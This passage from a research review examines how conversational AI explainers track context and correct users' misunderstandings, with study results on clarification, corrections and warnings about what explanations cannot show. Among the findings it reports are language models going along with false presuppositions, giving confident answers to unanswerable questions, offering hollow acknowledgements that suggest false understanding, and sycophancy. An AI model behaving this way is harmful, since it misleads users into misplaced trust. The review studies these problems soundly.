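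The chat group did better at this final task (p = 0.004), although the groups had started about equal. The reported test statistic implies that a randomly chosen member of the chat group would outscore a randomly chosen member of the report group about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. The chat group did not feel they understood the model any better and were no more confident in their predictions.

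The analysis covers only 107 of the 200 participants. Mindlin and colleagues excluded people who rushed, failed attention checks or did not finish. They also excluded anyone who justified a final prediction with a feature the researchers had invented, which had no effect on the model. This last rule was meant to catch inattentive people, but it may also have removed people who had tried and failed to understand the explanations. The remaining groups were almost equal in size (53 and 54), which is reassuring but does not rule out bias.

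The result also provides little evidence about carrying context between turns. The menu spelled out each question in full, so the system never had to infer what a user had omitted. The benefit may have come from letting users choose what to read and see one answer at a time.

In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) had human experts pose as a chatbot so that participants could converse freely. They showed 120 people explanations of how three neural networks had classified the same images. The networks gave identical answers, and participants had to use the explanations to pick the network that would be most accurate on new images. Half then discussed an explanation with one of the experts, while the other half spent 15 minutes reading. Everyone then repeated the task.

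Conversation improved accuracy by about 12 percentage points relative to reading for both types of explanation in the study. Among participants who saw explanations from LIME, accuracy rose from 38% to 53% for those who had a conversation and from 37% to 40% for those who read. Among participants who saw heatmaps from a method called Grad-CAM, it rose from 82% to 92% for those who had a conversation and fell from 81% to 79% for those who read. Random guessing would give about 33%, so people who saw LIME's explanations had learned almost nothing from them before the conversation.

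Conversations averaged 27.4 turns, and many questions were about basic ideas in machine learning or how the explanation method worked. The experts answered these questions, while the readers only had more time with the explanation, so the conversation group may have improved because it received more information. A fairer comparison would have given the readers written answers to common questions. The experts could also interpret follow-up questions with human skill, so the study shows what a very good conversational explainer might achieve rather than what the systems of 2023 could do.

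### Conversation and misplaced trust

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested whether conversation helped people decide when to follow a model's advice. Each of the 306 participants judged ten loan applications. They made a first decision alone, saw the advice of a model that was right 70% of the time, and then made a final decision. A control group saw only the advice. Other groups could explore explanations using a dashboard, a chat with buttons, a similar chat that drew attention to the features they had relied on, or a GPT-4 agent that took typed questions.

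| Average result | Advice only | Dashboard | Button chat | Chat about user's reasons | GPT-4 agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed with a correct decision when the advice was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Switched to the advice when it was right and they were wrong | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Time spent, in minutes | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

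Every kind of explanation made people more likely to abandon a correct decision in favour of bad advice, and the GPT-4 agent had the largest effect. Its users were also worse than the other groups given explanations at identifying the features that most influenced the model. People spent up to three times as long deciding, but the differences in final accuracy were not statistically significant.

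According to the abstract, users understood more with the chat than with the dashboard, but the tests in the article showed no significant difference. This null result may help explain Mindlin and colleagues' result. Their report showed everything at once, whereas a dashboard already lets people choose what to look at. If that choice is what helps, turning a dashboard into a chat would add little.

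The figures for resisting bad advice are less precise than they look, because the model was wrong on only three of the ten applications and each person had at most three chances to resist it. He et al. added the GPT-4 agent as a follow-up comparison outside their registered plan. The agent did significantly worse than the dashboard on this measure, but not significantly worse than either of the other chats.

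He et al. suggest that explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something better than they do. They argue that fluent replies from a language model may strengthen this illusion by making explanations seem more plausible. If they are right, a more fluent explainer could make divergence harder to notice. For example, a loan applicant who has received ten sensible replies has more reason to trust the eleventh, even if it describes a different applicant.

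### What the explainer tracks and what the user knows

The tests of TalkToModel and SimXAI measured how well the system followed the user, but not whether users knew which case or group the system was talking about. Mathur and Desai make the related complaint that researchers still tend to evaluate explanations in isolation instead of as part of a conversation.

People sometimes clarify which result an explanation refers to. *Informing Design and Research Concerning Conversationally Explainable AI Systems* (2026) analyses 35 conversations in which one person explained a model's estimates of the other's personality, based on the other's taste in music. One explainer told the listener that they scored highly on openness and listed several characteristics, such as being imaginative. The listener asked whether these were different grades. The explainer gave the score for another trait, agreeableness,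 and added, "The reasons that I gave was all for openness", which made clear which score the earlier explanation was about. Explainers in the study also pointed out false presuppositions in listeners' questions, an ability that research on conversational explainers has given little attention.

The SimXAI study came closest to asking users about context, by having participants rate how well the chatbot had kept track of it. But the loan applicant would probably have rated the explainer highly, since "approved" seemed to answer their question. A better test would stop users after a reply and ask whose application the reply was about.

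## Language models that assume shared context

SimXAI gave a language model the whole conversation so that the model could identify what "it" referred to in a follow-up question. Ordinary chatbots interpret questions in much the same way. Before each reply, the application sends the model one long text containing the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies. The model's context window is the most text it can process at once. To write a reply, the model calculates a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the reply is complete.

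The text records what the user and the model said, but not how the user understood it. If the loan applicant misunderstands "approved", the text is the same as if they had understood the word correctly. The model may infer something about the user's beliefs while it computes a reply, but it keeps no separate record of them that a developer could inspect. It also has nothing like TalkToModel's `filter` operation to specify which case a reply is about, so a fluent answer to "What if I had only one loan?" could use either the applicant's real income or the hypothetical one.

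Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, describe what an assistant should ideally do with an ambiguous request. If *D* is the conversation so far and *z* is one possible reading of the request, the assistant should give each reading a probability *p*(*z* | *D*). When the user adds a clarification *c*, Bayes' rule updates it:

*p*(*z* | *D*, *c*) ∝ *p*(*c* | *z*, *D*) × *p*(*z* | *D*)

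Suppose the explainer assigns a 60% probability that the applicant means their real income and a 40% probability that they mean the hypothetical one. The applicant then adds, "I mean on my actual salary". If they are 50 times more likely to say this when they mean their real income, the probability of the hypothetical reading falls to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 50), or about 1.3%.

Lin and colleagues argue that models often behave as if they had settled on one reading too early. In the extreme case, the other reading has a probability of zero, and no clarification can raise it because zero times anything is zero. Real models are less extreme and usually acknowledge a correction, but traces of the old reading can remain in their answers. These probabilities describe how a model behaves, and Lin and colleagues did not measure them inside a model.

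### Counting grounding acts

An assistant that is unsure what a user means can ask. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) compared how often people and models use three grounding acts. A clarification asks what the other person meant, and a follow-up question asks for more about something already understood. An acknowledgement, such as "I see", signals understanding, and they counted it only if it was the whole message.

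The study used 100 conversations from each of three settings: emotional support, English lessons and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. GPT-3.5 wrote a replacement for each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, given the conversation up to that point. GPT-4 then labelled the grounding acts in both versions. The table gives the percentage of messages containing each act, with people first and GPT-3.5 second.

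| Grounding act | Emotional support | Teaching | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.9 / 10.8 | 12.0 / 11.6 | 8.2 / 1.7 |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9 / 1.1 | 16.6 / 5.7 | 6.1 / 1.8 |
| Clarification | 3.1 / 0.0 | 3.8 / 0.6 | 0.3 / 0.0 |

Shaikh and colleagues report that the model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a grounding act. The figure depends on the method of averaging, and a simple average of the nine reductions in the table is about 73%. The reductions also varied a lot. In the English lessons, the model asked almost as many follow-up questions as the teachers did. The model almost never asked for clarification in any of the three settings, but people didn't ask for much either.

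The model also tended to use these acts at different points from people. Shaikh and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the proportion of messages on which two parties agree, and *p*ₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For clarifications, the average κ between GPT-3.5 and people was almost exactly 0. But two people don't agree very closely about when to use a grounding act either, with an average κ of about 0.38 in the emotional support conversations.

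Training seems to be part of the cause. Developers commonly train chat models on pairs of answers, adjusting the model to favour the preferred answer in each pair. When Shaikh and colleagues trained an open model, Mistral 7B, this way, its agreement with people on all three acts declined as training went on. An earlier stage of training, on examples of good answers, had no clear effect. In the preference data, 13.8% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. Someone who compares two replies without seeing the rest of the conversation will often prefer the one that starts the task, and never sees the later misunderstanding that a question might have prevented.

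### Breakdowns in logged conversations

In that experiment, the model only filled in single turns of conversations between people. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied logs of people using chatbots. The logs included WildChat, a set of conversations with OpenAI models, and conversations from Microsoft's Bing Chat. For comparison, they used conversations in which a person played the assistant.

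When a model misunderstood them, users could correct it, reword their request, or give up and restart the session. Corrections and rewordings together made up about 23% of users' messages to chatbots, compared with about 7% of messages to human assistants. Among WildChat users with several sessions, 10.7% of sessions began with the user correcting or rewording a request from the previous 30 minutes.

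The chatbots asked for clarification in 2% of their messages, while users did so in 6% of theirs. The chatbots gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of messages, compared with 5% for people playing the assistant. A long answer may cover what the user meant, but the user then has to find it. The chatbots also produced more acknowledgements than people did, the opposite of the earlier result. The later study included acknowledgements at the start of longer messages, such as "I can help you write a story". These are easy for a model to generate and can give users a false impression that it has understood them.

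Users were more likely to signal a misunderstanding if they had just signalled one. In WildChat, the probability was 12% at the start of a conversation and 30% right after an earlier signal. In Bing Chat, it rose from 8% to 32%. The first repair is therefore a useful warning, much like the first recognition error in a telephone system. One breakdown may not cause the next, though, because a vague request or a task beyond the model's abilities could cause several in a row.

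These figures include only the misunderstandings that users noticed, so they would exclude the loan applicant who reads "approved" and closes the window. The tasks also differed between the sets of conversations, which may partly explain the contrast with human assistants.

Shaikh and colleagues used WildChat to build RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening requests. The assistant should ask a clarifying or follow-up question in response to some and answer the others directly. Seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correctly handled 96% of the requests that needed no question. On the rest, they asked the right kind of question about 2% of the time.

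That 2% probably makes the models look worse than they were. In the benchmark, the right response is a question whenever another model predicted, from the opening request alone, that the user would later need to clarify, correct or follow up. One such request is "What causes tailbone pain?", which a model could reasonably answer with a list of common causes. Answering "I need to remove a heart" without asking what the user means is harder to defend.

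### False assumptions inside questions

A question can reveal a user's mistaken belief. Lachenmaier and colleagues tested whether models would detect such mistakes, using 38 policy claims from an official German voting-advice tool and four parties' positions on them. For example, they asked whether voters had discovered that the centre-right CDU/CSU wanted to replace the euro with a German currency, although the party did not want this. They put 882 such questions to each model three times, in German, and people judged the replies.

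| Reply to the false presupposition | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected it | 38.1% | 20.7% | 10.4% |
| Went along with it | 41.4% | 31.3% | 64.1% |
| Unclear | 20.5% | 48.1% | 25.5% |

Some of these failures were due to missing knowledge, so the researchers also asked directly whether each party held each position, three times in the affirmative and three in the negative. Even when GPT-4o answered all six correctly, it rejected the corresponding false presupposition on all three attempts for only 53% of the loaded questions. For the other 47%, it had the relevant fact but did not use it consistently.

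GPT-4o also answered direct questions more accurately when the correct answer was "yes" (89.5%) than when it was "no" (63.6%). Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that models may be imitating people's reluctance to contradict each other, but a simple bias towards "yes" would produce the same pattern.

An explainer needs to recognize and correct false presuppositions once a misunderstanding has begun. Suppose the loan applicant has misread "approved" and asks, "So once I've paid off one loan, how soon will I get the money?" The question reveals the mistake, and an explainer that replied "within five days" would miss its best chance to correct it. But the original question, "What if I had only one loan?", presupposes nothing false, so even an explainer that rejected every false presupposition could still answer it for the wrong applicant.

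Newer models had similar trouble with questions that have no answer. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, gave five models 2,600 maths problems that lacked the information needed to solve them. The models recognised this in 18% to 45% of cases, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 42% and GPT-4o at 41%. They were told to put a final answer in a box, which may have encouraged them to supply one. When Claude gave an unjustified answer, it still mentioned the problem with the question about 70% of the time, according to a fairly rough automatic classifier.

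Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, is the newest test subject named in these studies. The strongest models of late 2026 may do much better, so the percentages are not estimates of how often those models fail.

### Working without a shared view

In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) paired 40 people with GPT-4.1 to solve puzzles by text chat, with neither partner able to see what the other was working from. One partner, the Helper, could see a target pattern of four pieces. The other, the Worker, had 24 pieces, many of them similar, and had to recreate the pattern from the Helper's instructions. The person was the Helper in half the pairs and the Worker in the rest.

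Whenever the Worker sent a message, the Helper also received a picture of the Worker's progress in the shared-view condition, but had only the Worker's words in the non-shared-view condition. The second condition is closer to a conversation with an explainer, where the user can't see the internal state and the explainer can't see the user's mental model.

Pairs without a shared view reproduced the pattern significantly less often. In earlier experiments, pairs of people compensated for a missing view by talking more, with more confirmations and requests for clarification. The pairs with GPT-4.1 used about as many words without a shared view as with one. When the model was the Worker, it asked for clarification less often without a shared view, and its human partner made fewer repairs.

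The pairs were therefore making more mistakes and correcting fewer of them, as one would expect if people mostly repair the mistakes they can see. A Helper who receives "I've placed the piece" has no reason to object. However, the evidence is weaker than the reported significance levels suggest. The test statistics are too large for a comparison between individual people, so the analysis must have treated each puzzle as a separate observation even though each person solved several. Only ten people took each role in each condition.

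The model also missed chances to clarify. In one exchange without a shared view, a human Worker asked, "is that right?" GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the Worker's progress and moved on to the next piece instead of asking the Worker to describe the board.

The model had numbered the pieces internally and sometimes mentioned the numbers. Some human Helpers reduced the ambiguity by starting to use these numbers in instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". An explainer could deliberately label the real applicant A and the hypothetical one B, so that the user could ask, "What if A had only one loan?" The user would still have to remember which applicant was which, as the Helpers did with the numbered pieces.

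### Corrections that leave the old assumption in place

Even if a user corrects a misunderstanding, the correction may not last. Poelitz and colleagues found cases in their message logs where GPT-4.1 didn't update its assumptions after a correction, but they didn't count these cases. In their example, from the shared-view condition, a person told the model to rotate a cream-coloured piece by 90 degrees. In the next puzzle, the model placed the same piece unrotated, and the person had to repeat the instruction.

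The researchers call this forgetting, but the model may have treated the instruction as applying only to the first puzzle. Lewis's rule that a supposition stays in force "until further notice" would support the person, but the start of a new puzzle could count as notice. The model could have asked, "Should I rotate this piece again?"

Lin and colleagues tested corrections more systematically. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash writing, planning and coding tasks in which the user made an ambiguous request in one turn and clarified it in another. Both models did better when the clarification came first. Pro succeeded on 50.0% of tasks in that order and 42.8% in the reverse order, while Flash succeeded on 55.4% and 45.7%. Pro followed the explicit constraints equally well in both orders, at about 74%, so it probably hadn't just lost track of what the user had said.

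Traces of the old reading were about twice as common in coding tasks as in writing tasks. Lin and colleagues suggest that an early assumption in a program spreads to its data formats and interfaces, so changing one line is not enough to remove it. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged success and leftover traces, and it may have missed the same problems when grading that it missed when writing. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the order effect could partly reflect the weight models give to recent text.

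In the maths study, Lachenmaier and colleagues followed up each reply with "Are you sure?" or a more pointed question. When GPT-4o had answered an unanswerable problem, it kept its answer about three-quarters of the time. But a DeepSeek model kept its correct answers to answerable problems only 57% of the time after a plain "Are you sure?" Whether a model changes its answer when challenged is therefore not a reliable sign of whether it misunderstood the problem.

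Asking the model to restate the context is a better check, but the restatement can be wrong too. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (Bensen, 2026) describes a coding session in which Bensen told a model that he would unify some code with a framework later, but needed a quick way out that day. The model replied, "Got it", and promised a plan with "no 'later we'll unify'". Bensen thinks the model turned his commitment into a prohibition. The model may only have meant that the plan would not rely on future work, and a single case from one person's sessions doesn't show how common such errors are. But a chat model, like SimXAI, writes its own restatements, so nothing guarantees that they match the assumption behind the answer.

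### Prompting models to check more often

Shaikh and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of instructing a model to use more grounding acts. In the emotional support conversations, they told GPT-3.5 to ask for clarification when necessary, ask follow-up questions and acknowledge what the other person said. Follow-up questions rose from 11% of its messages to 42%, above the human rate of 28%. Clarifications rose only from zero to 1.2%, and their timing agreed with people's slightly less than expected by chance.

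The researchers in the 2025 study got better results with a more selective approach. They trained a small model to predict from a user's message whether the conversation would run into trouble, and added an instruction to ask a question only when the small model predicted trouble. This raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B on RIFTS to 54%, while the best model without such help scored 27%. But the researchers had also used similar predictors to choose the benchmark's requests, keeping those with the most confident correct predictions. On ordinary WildChat requests, the predictor was only modestly better than chance.

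Telling an assistant to adapt to what people understand can make it seem more attentive without improving what they learn. In *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025) studied 277 people who talked to Llama 3.1 70B about black holes, the sleep cycle or the board game Quarto. The model had only a basic instruction to explain when talking to one group, but with the other it was instructed to monitor what the person understood and adapt its explanations, which the researchers call co-constructing an explanation.

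The detailed instructions led the model to test people's knowledge more often, and people responded by offering more information and explanations of their own. They rated its co-constructive behaviour 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.7 for the basic version. But the two groups did not differ significantly in comprehension (74.6% of questions correct with the detailed instructions and 75.1% with the basic version) or in applying what they had learned. Scores varied more with the detailed instructions, so the instructions may have helped some people and hindered others.

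The model was better at asking what people understood than at using their answers. When people signalled that they hadn't understood, its next explanations were simpler on average for sleep and black holes but more complex for Quarto. Only 14 conversations contained such a signal, so the differences between topics may be due to chance.

A common objection to more checking is that people dislike needless questions, and research that Lachenmaier and colleagues review gives this some support. Models often ask generic questions that miss the real source of trouble, and they ask more of them as a conversation goes on, whereas people usually give up after one or two attempts. However, *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that people were more satisfied with an assistant that asked two clarifying questions before answering, and felt that it understood them better. The researchers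 had selected these questions from a larger set, so the questions were probably better than most that users encounter.

In the same experiment, each of the 180 participants used the assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. Two of the three answers broke a stated requirement, for example by scheduling the installation in two weeks when the user needed it within one. Participants could compare each answer with a list of their requirements on the same screen.

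| Average result | No questions | Two clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The assistant's questions made people more likely to accept the answer that followed. Acceptance rose by a similar amount for correct and faulty answers, so people did not become noticeably worse at telling the two apart. Some of the increase was reasonable, because the assistant used people's replies to tailor its answer.

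People who had answered questions accepted an answer 60% of the time when its fault was in a part of the decision that a question had covered, and 43% of the time when the fault was elsewhere. They were also less likely to point out a fault in a part they had discussed (23%, compared with 37% elsewhere). The parts that no question had covered matched people's preferences less well, which may have led people to look at them more closely.

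Explainers therefore have a reason to restate the context even after asking about it. If the explainer asks, "Do you mean with your actual income?" and the applicant says yes, the applicant may assume that the next answer uses 35,000. Answering "With your income of 35,000 and one loan, refused" lets them check that it does. The explainer could also skip the question and answer for both incomes: "Refused at 35,000, approved at 40,000." That is shorter than asking, because there are only two possible readings and each has a one-word result.

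## Telling users what an explanation cannot answer: a 2026 experiment

Users can know which case an explanation is about and still read too much into it. Sokol and Flach wanted contextfulness to prevent this too, by having explainers state where an explanation holds. In *Explanation Navigator*, published in September 2026, Yueqing Xuan, Kacper Sokol and Danula Hettiachchi tested a way to do this in conversation. They interviewed nine people to find out how such mistakes arise, then built a chatbot to correct these mistakes and tested it with 316 other people.

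Both studies used a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit from 0 to 100, with 50 as the pass mark. Its six inputs included the share of payments an applicant had made on time and the number of loans they had held. The interviews were about an applicant named Alex, who scored 31.

### Three explanations and four questions

The interviewees saw three explanations of Alex's score, one at a time. The first was a feature importance chart, which shows how far each factor moved the score up or down from a baseline, roughly the score of an average applicant. The six contributions account for the whole difference:

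31 = baseline + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*₆

The second was a counterfactual explanation, which gave the smallest set of changes that would have got Alex approved. The third was a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, one for each factor. Each curve showed how Alex's score would change if that factor varied and the other five stayed the same.

After two minutes with each explanation, participants answered four questions using that explanation alone. None of the three contains the answers to all four.

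| Question | Feature importance | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which three factors had the biggest impact on the score? | Yes | No | No |
| Did Alex's current value of a factor help or hurt? | Yes | No | No |
| Would increasing a factor raise or lower the score? | No | No | Yes |
| What could Alex change to score 50? | No | Yes | Yes |

Participants generally answered correctly when the explanation contained the answer. When it didn't, they rarely said so and instead made up a rule for working out the answer. All nine ranked the factors by the shape of their ICE curves, and seven assumed that the factors in the counterfactual were the most important ones.

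One participant, looking at the feature importance chart, said that three factors had "contributed negatively, so their values were low and we need to increase them". Negative contributions often do come from low values, but the chart doesn't show whether they do. Suppose the network gives its best scores to people who have held three loans, and Alex has held five. His number of loans then contributes negatively because it is too high, and a sixth loan would lower the score further.

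Another participant saw that the on-time payment rate had the steepest ICE curve and concluded that it had affected Alex's score the most. A steep curve means that changing the payment rate would change the score a lot. But if Alex pays on time about as often as the average applicant, the payment rate does little to explain why Alex's score differs from the average applicant's.

The researchers call these explanations "leaky", after a term that the programmer Joel Spolsky used in 2002 for software that hides details its users sometimes need. An explanation is leaky if users can't interpret it correctly without knowing something it leaves out about how it was made. Whether an explanation is leaky depends on the question. An ICE curve is a good answer to "What if I paid on time more often?", and users can interpret it without knowing how the program drew it. But a user who asks which factor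 mattered most needs to know that the program varied one factor at a time and never compared their contributions.

Clearer charts may not help. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) found that people were more likely to misinterpret highly comprehensible explanations, and were overconfident when they did.

### Why more explanations did not help

The researchers next showed participants a dashboard with all three explanations, which together answered all four questions. Participants tended to pick a favourite and use it for every question. The participant who had misread the negative contributions ranked the factors from the ICE curves, then looked at the feature importance chart. The chart seemed to match the ranking, which the participant took as proof that ICE curves show importance. Another participant could not make sense of the feature importance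 chart and ignored it.

Participants then chose one explanation and asked a chatbot about it. Like TalkToModel, it identified what the user wanted to know and ran a suitable explanation method. It gave people the right information, but some still misunderstood the explanation they had chosen. One participant read about feature importance, asked why the ICE curves could not provide a ranking, and said they would rather keep using the curves. The chatbot had answered their question without telling them that the curves could not answer it.

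These interviews show that the right explanation can fail to correct a misunderstanding, but not how often this happens. There were only nine participants, and each had already explained their reasoning aloud to an interviewer, which may have made them reluctant to abandon it. They also all used the dashboard before the chatbot, so the chatbot was tested on misunderstandings that the dashboard had already failed to correct.

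### Checking the question against the explanation

The researchers then extended the chatbot so that it would address the misunderstanding first. The new version, which they named Explanation Navigator, handles each question in four steps:

1. Work out what the user wants to know.
2. Check whether the explanation on the screen can answer that.
3. If it can't, say so and give the reason.
4. Show an explanation that can, and say why it is suitable.

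If the explanation on the screen is suitable, the chatbot answers from it and skips the last two steps.

The language model GPT-5.1 does the first two steps using a written record for each type of explanation. Each record contains the explanation's purpose, how the program produces it, and conclusions it does not support. According to the record for ICE curves, for example, they test one factor at a time and so cannot rank the factors. Ordinary code runs the explanation methods, so the model does not make up the numbers. The model then writes the reply from the results and the record.

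If a user looking at ICE curves asks which factor mattered most, the chatbot explains why the curves can't show this and then displays a feature importance chart. The original curves stay on the screen, so the user can compare the two. This is close to announcing a context shift, because the chatbot tells the user that it is switching to a different explanation and why.

The researchers decided against listing every limitation at the start because each method has many, and users would have to work out which ones mattered for their question. The chatbot instead waits for a relevant question. This keeps the warnings short, but the chatbot can only correct mistakes that show up in what people ask, so someone who ranks the factors from the ICE curves without asking about it gets no warning.

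A question is also only weak evidence of a mistake. A user who asks "Which factor mattered most?" may think the curves show this, or may know they don't and want another chart. The chatbot gives the same reply in both cases, which seems reasonable because the second user loses only the time it takes to read a sentence or two.

In a sample of 100 questions from the later experiment, the language model picked an appropriate explanation method 83 times. The researchers did not report separately how often it was right about whether the explanation on the screen could answer the question. Getting that wrong could do more harm, because the chatbot might tell a user to distrust a correct conclusion.

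### What refutation texts add

The last two steps are based on research into refutation texts, which teachers use to correct misconceptions about science. According to Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024), in *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*, such texts usually contain the misconception, a statement that it is wrong, and the correct information, often with an explanation. One theory of why this works is that old beliefs stay in memory even after people learn new ones, so reading both together lets people compare them and makes the correct one more likely to come to mind later.

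Danielson and colleagues combined 76 studies with 10,265 participants in total. Each study compared a refutation text with another text covering the same information. People who read refutation texts held more accurate beliefs afterwards, by 0.37 standard deviations on average. If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen reader of a refutation text would score higher than a randomly chosen reader of the other text about 60% of the time. The analysis found little sign of publication bias.

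The effect is modest and does not appear in every study. In *Refuting misconceptions in medical physiology*, medical students improved after reading refutation texts, but not significantly more than students who read standard texts. Both kinds of text gave the correct answer and explained it, which may have been enough for students to improve.

Refuting a misconception is also easier in one respect for the writer of a text than for a chatbot, because the writer chooses the misconception in advance. Danielson and colleagues excluded studies in which people learned through dialogue with a teacher or a computer tutor, so their average doesn't show whether refutations work in conversation.

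### Testing the chatbot

For the online experiment, the researchers assigned each of the 316 participants to one explanation type, either feature importance or ICE curves, and one of three conditions. In the baseline condition, people saw the explanation with a brief note about what it showed. In the scope disclosure condition, they could also question a chatbot that told them when the explanation couldn't answer their question and why, but didn't offer a different explanation. In the third condition, they used the full Explanation Navigator. Each of the six groups had 51 to 54 people.

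Everyone studied the explanations for two sample applicants, and the chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each. The researchers then took the chatbot away and tested everyone on two new applicants, so participants had to rely on what they had learned about that type of explanation.

The test had ten questions, five for each applicant. They covered the same four topics as the interviews, plus whether a conclusion would hold for other applicants. The explanation gave enough information to answer four of them. For the other six, the correct response was "Cannot tell from this explanation", which was an option on every question.

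| Percentage correct | Baseline | Scope disclosure | Explanation Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance, all questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Feature importance, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Feature importance, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves, all questions | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |
| ICE curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

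Random guessing would have scored about 28% on the unanswerable questions about feature importance, so people with only the chart and a note did no better than chance. They did even worse with the ICE curves, presumably because the curves seemed to offer an answer.

Telling people about the limits of an explanation helped, and adding a suitable explanation helped more. Both differences were statistically significant for both explanation types. The researchers suggest that the second explanation provides a contrast. Someone who has seen a chart that ranks the factors may more easily recognise that an ICE curve does not rank them.

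The full chatbot's users also did about 13 points better than the baseline group on the answerable questions, for both explanation types. "Cannot tell" was always wrong on those questions, so scores would have fallen if the chatbot had merely made people more willing to choose it. Users had also learned something about what the explanations do show.

The overall figures for feature importance do not quite fit the others. With four answerable questions and six unanswerable ones, the overall score should be

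0.4 × (score on answerable questions) + 0.6 × (score on unanswerable questions).

This gives 44.3% for the baseline and 71.6% for the full chatbot, instead of the reported 49.3% and 76.0%. The scope disclosure figure matches the reported one. The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion, since the full chatbot leads the baseline by about 27 points in both sets of figures.

The scope disclosure group, which received warnings without an alternative, rated the feature importance chart as less detailed than the baseline group did, although the chart was the same. Users of the full chatbot did not rate the chart as less detailed, and they rated their chatbot as more useful than the scope disclosure group rated theirs. Ratings of detail for the ICE curves did not differ significantly. The warnings probably made people notice what was missing, as intended, but an explainer that only points out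 what a chart can't show may be frustrating to use.

### What the experiment leaves open

Comparisons with the baseline group exaggerate the effect of the warnings. The baseline group spent an average of 10.1 minutes on the study, while the two chatbot groups spent 15.7 and 16.2 minutes. The researchers also told only the chatbot groups that the participants' goal was to identify what the explanation could and could not show. One of the sample questions they gave these groups, whether the explanation applied only to this applicant or to many others, was close to a test question. A baseline group with the same instructions and an extra six minutes might have done considerably better.

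The comparison between the two chatbots is more reliable, because their users had the same instructions and spent similar amounts of time. It shows that adding a suitable explanation to a warning improves understanding. It doesn't show whether the warning is necessary, because no group used a chatbot that fetched suitable explanations without a warning. The researchers left this condition out because that approach had already failed in the interviews. But the interviews had only nine participants, and the online participants might have learned much of the same lesson from the contrast between two charts, even without a warning.

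Refutation research provides some indirect evidence here because it compares correct information alone with correct information plus a refutation. Based on that evidence, the warning probably adds some benefit, though less than the gap between the chatbot and the baseline might suggest.

The chatbot was also well prepared for this test, because its written record included mistakes from the interviews and most of the test questions covered the same topics. People might make other mistakes with an explanation that nobody had studied through interviews, and the chatbot would have to recognise them from general descriptions of the method. The test also came straight after the practice session, so it did not measure what people would remember a week later.

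An answer marked wrong on this test can still reflect a correct belief about the network. Someone who sees that Alex's low payment rate counted against the application might conclude that a higher rate would help. They are very likely right, but the answer is marked wrong because the chart alone doesn't establish it. For an applicant deciding what to do next, a sensible guess may be better than "Cannot tell", provided they know it is a guess. The experiment did not measure how confident people were in each answer.

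A language model classified more than three-quarters of the questions people asked the chatbots as ones their explanation could not answer. This suggests that such questions are common, but the interface offered suggested questions designed to explore the explanation's limits, and users might have asked fewer of them without these suggestions.

The experiment also did not test a context shift during a conversation. One applicant's details and chart were on the screen, and each question made clear whether it was about that applicant or about applicants in general, so nobody had to work out which case was meant. In the loan example, the applicant's question "What if I had only one loan?" is the kind of question an ICE curve can answer, so Explanation Navigator's check would find no problem even if the curve were for the hypothetical applicant with an income of 40,000. To catch this, the check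 would have to consider not only the kind of information the user wants but also whether the case they have in mind matches the one in the record.

### Experiments closer to announcing a shift

No published experiment appears to directly compare silent, restated and announced context shifts. Such a test would change the case under discussion partway through a conversation, vary only what the explainer said about the change, and then ask users which case the latest answer was about. A few studies resemble parts of this test.

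In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied changes in a chatbot's behaviour by scoring six traits, such as empathy and sycophancy, from the internal activity of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. In the main session, 246 people talked to the chatbot for ten minutes and then rated it on the same traits. One group saw no scores. Another saw a fixed chart of the scores at the start of the conversation. A third saw a chart that updated after every message and a notice naming the trait that had changed most, such as "Behavioral Swing: Empathetic".

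The measure of error was the typical distance between a person's six ratings and the model's average scores:

error = √[ (1/6) Σ (rating − score)² ]

People with either chart made smaller errors than people with none (*d* = 0.36, where *d* is the difference between group averages, measured in standard deviations). People with the updating chart did better than those with the fixed one (*d* = 0.32, p = 0.037). Both effects are small. A randomly chosen user of the updating chart would do better than a randomly chosen user of the fixed chart about 59% of the time.

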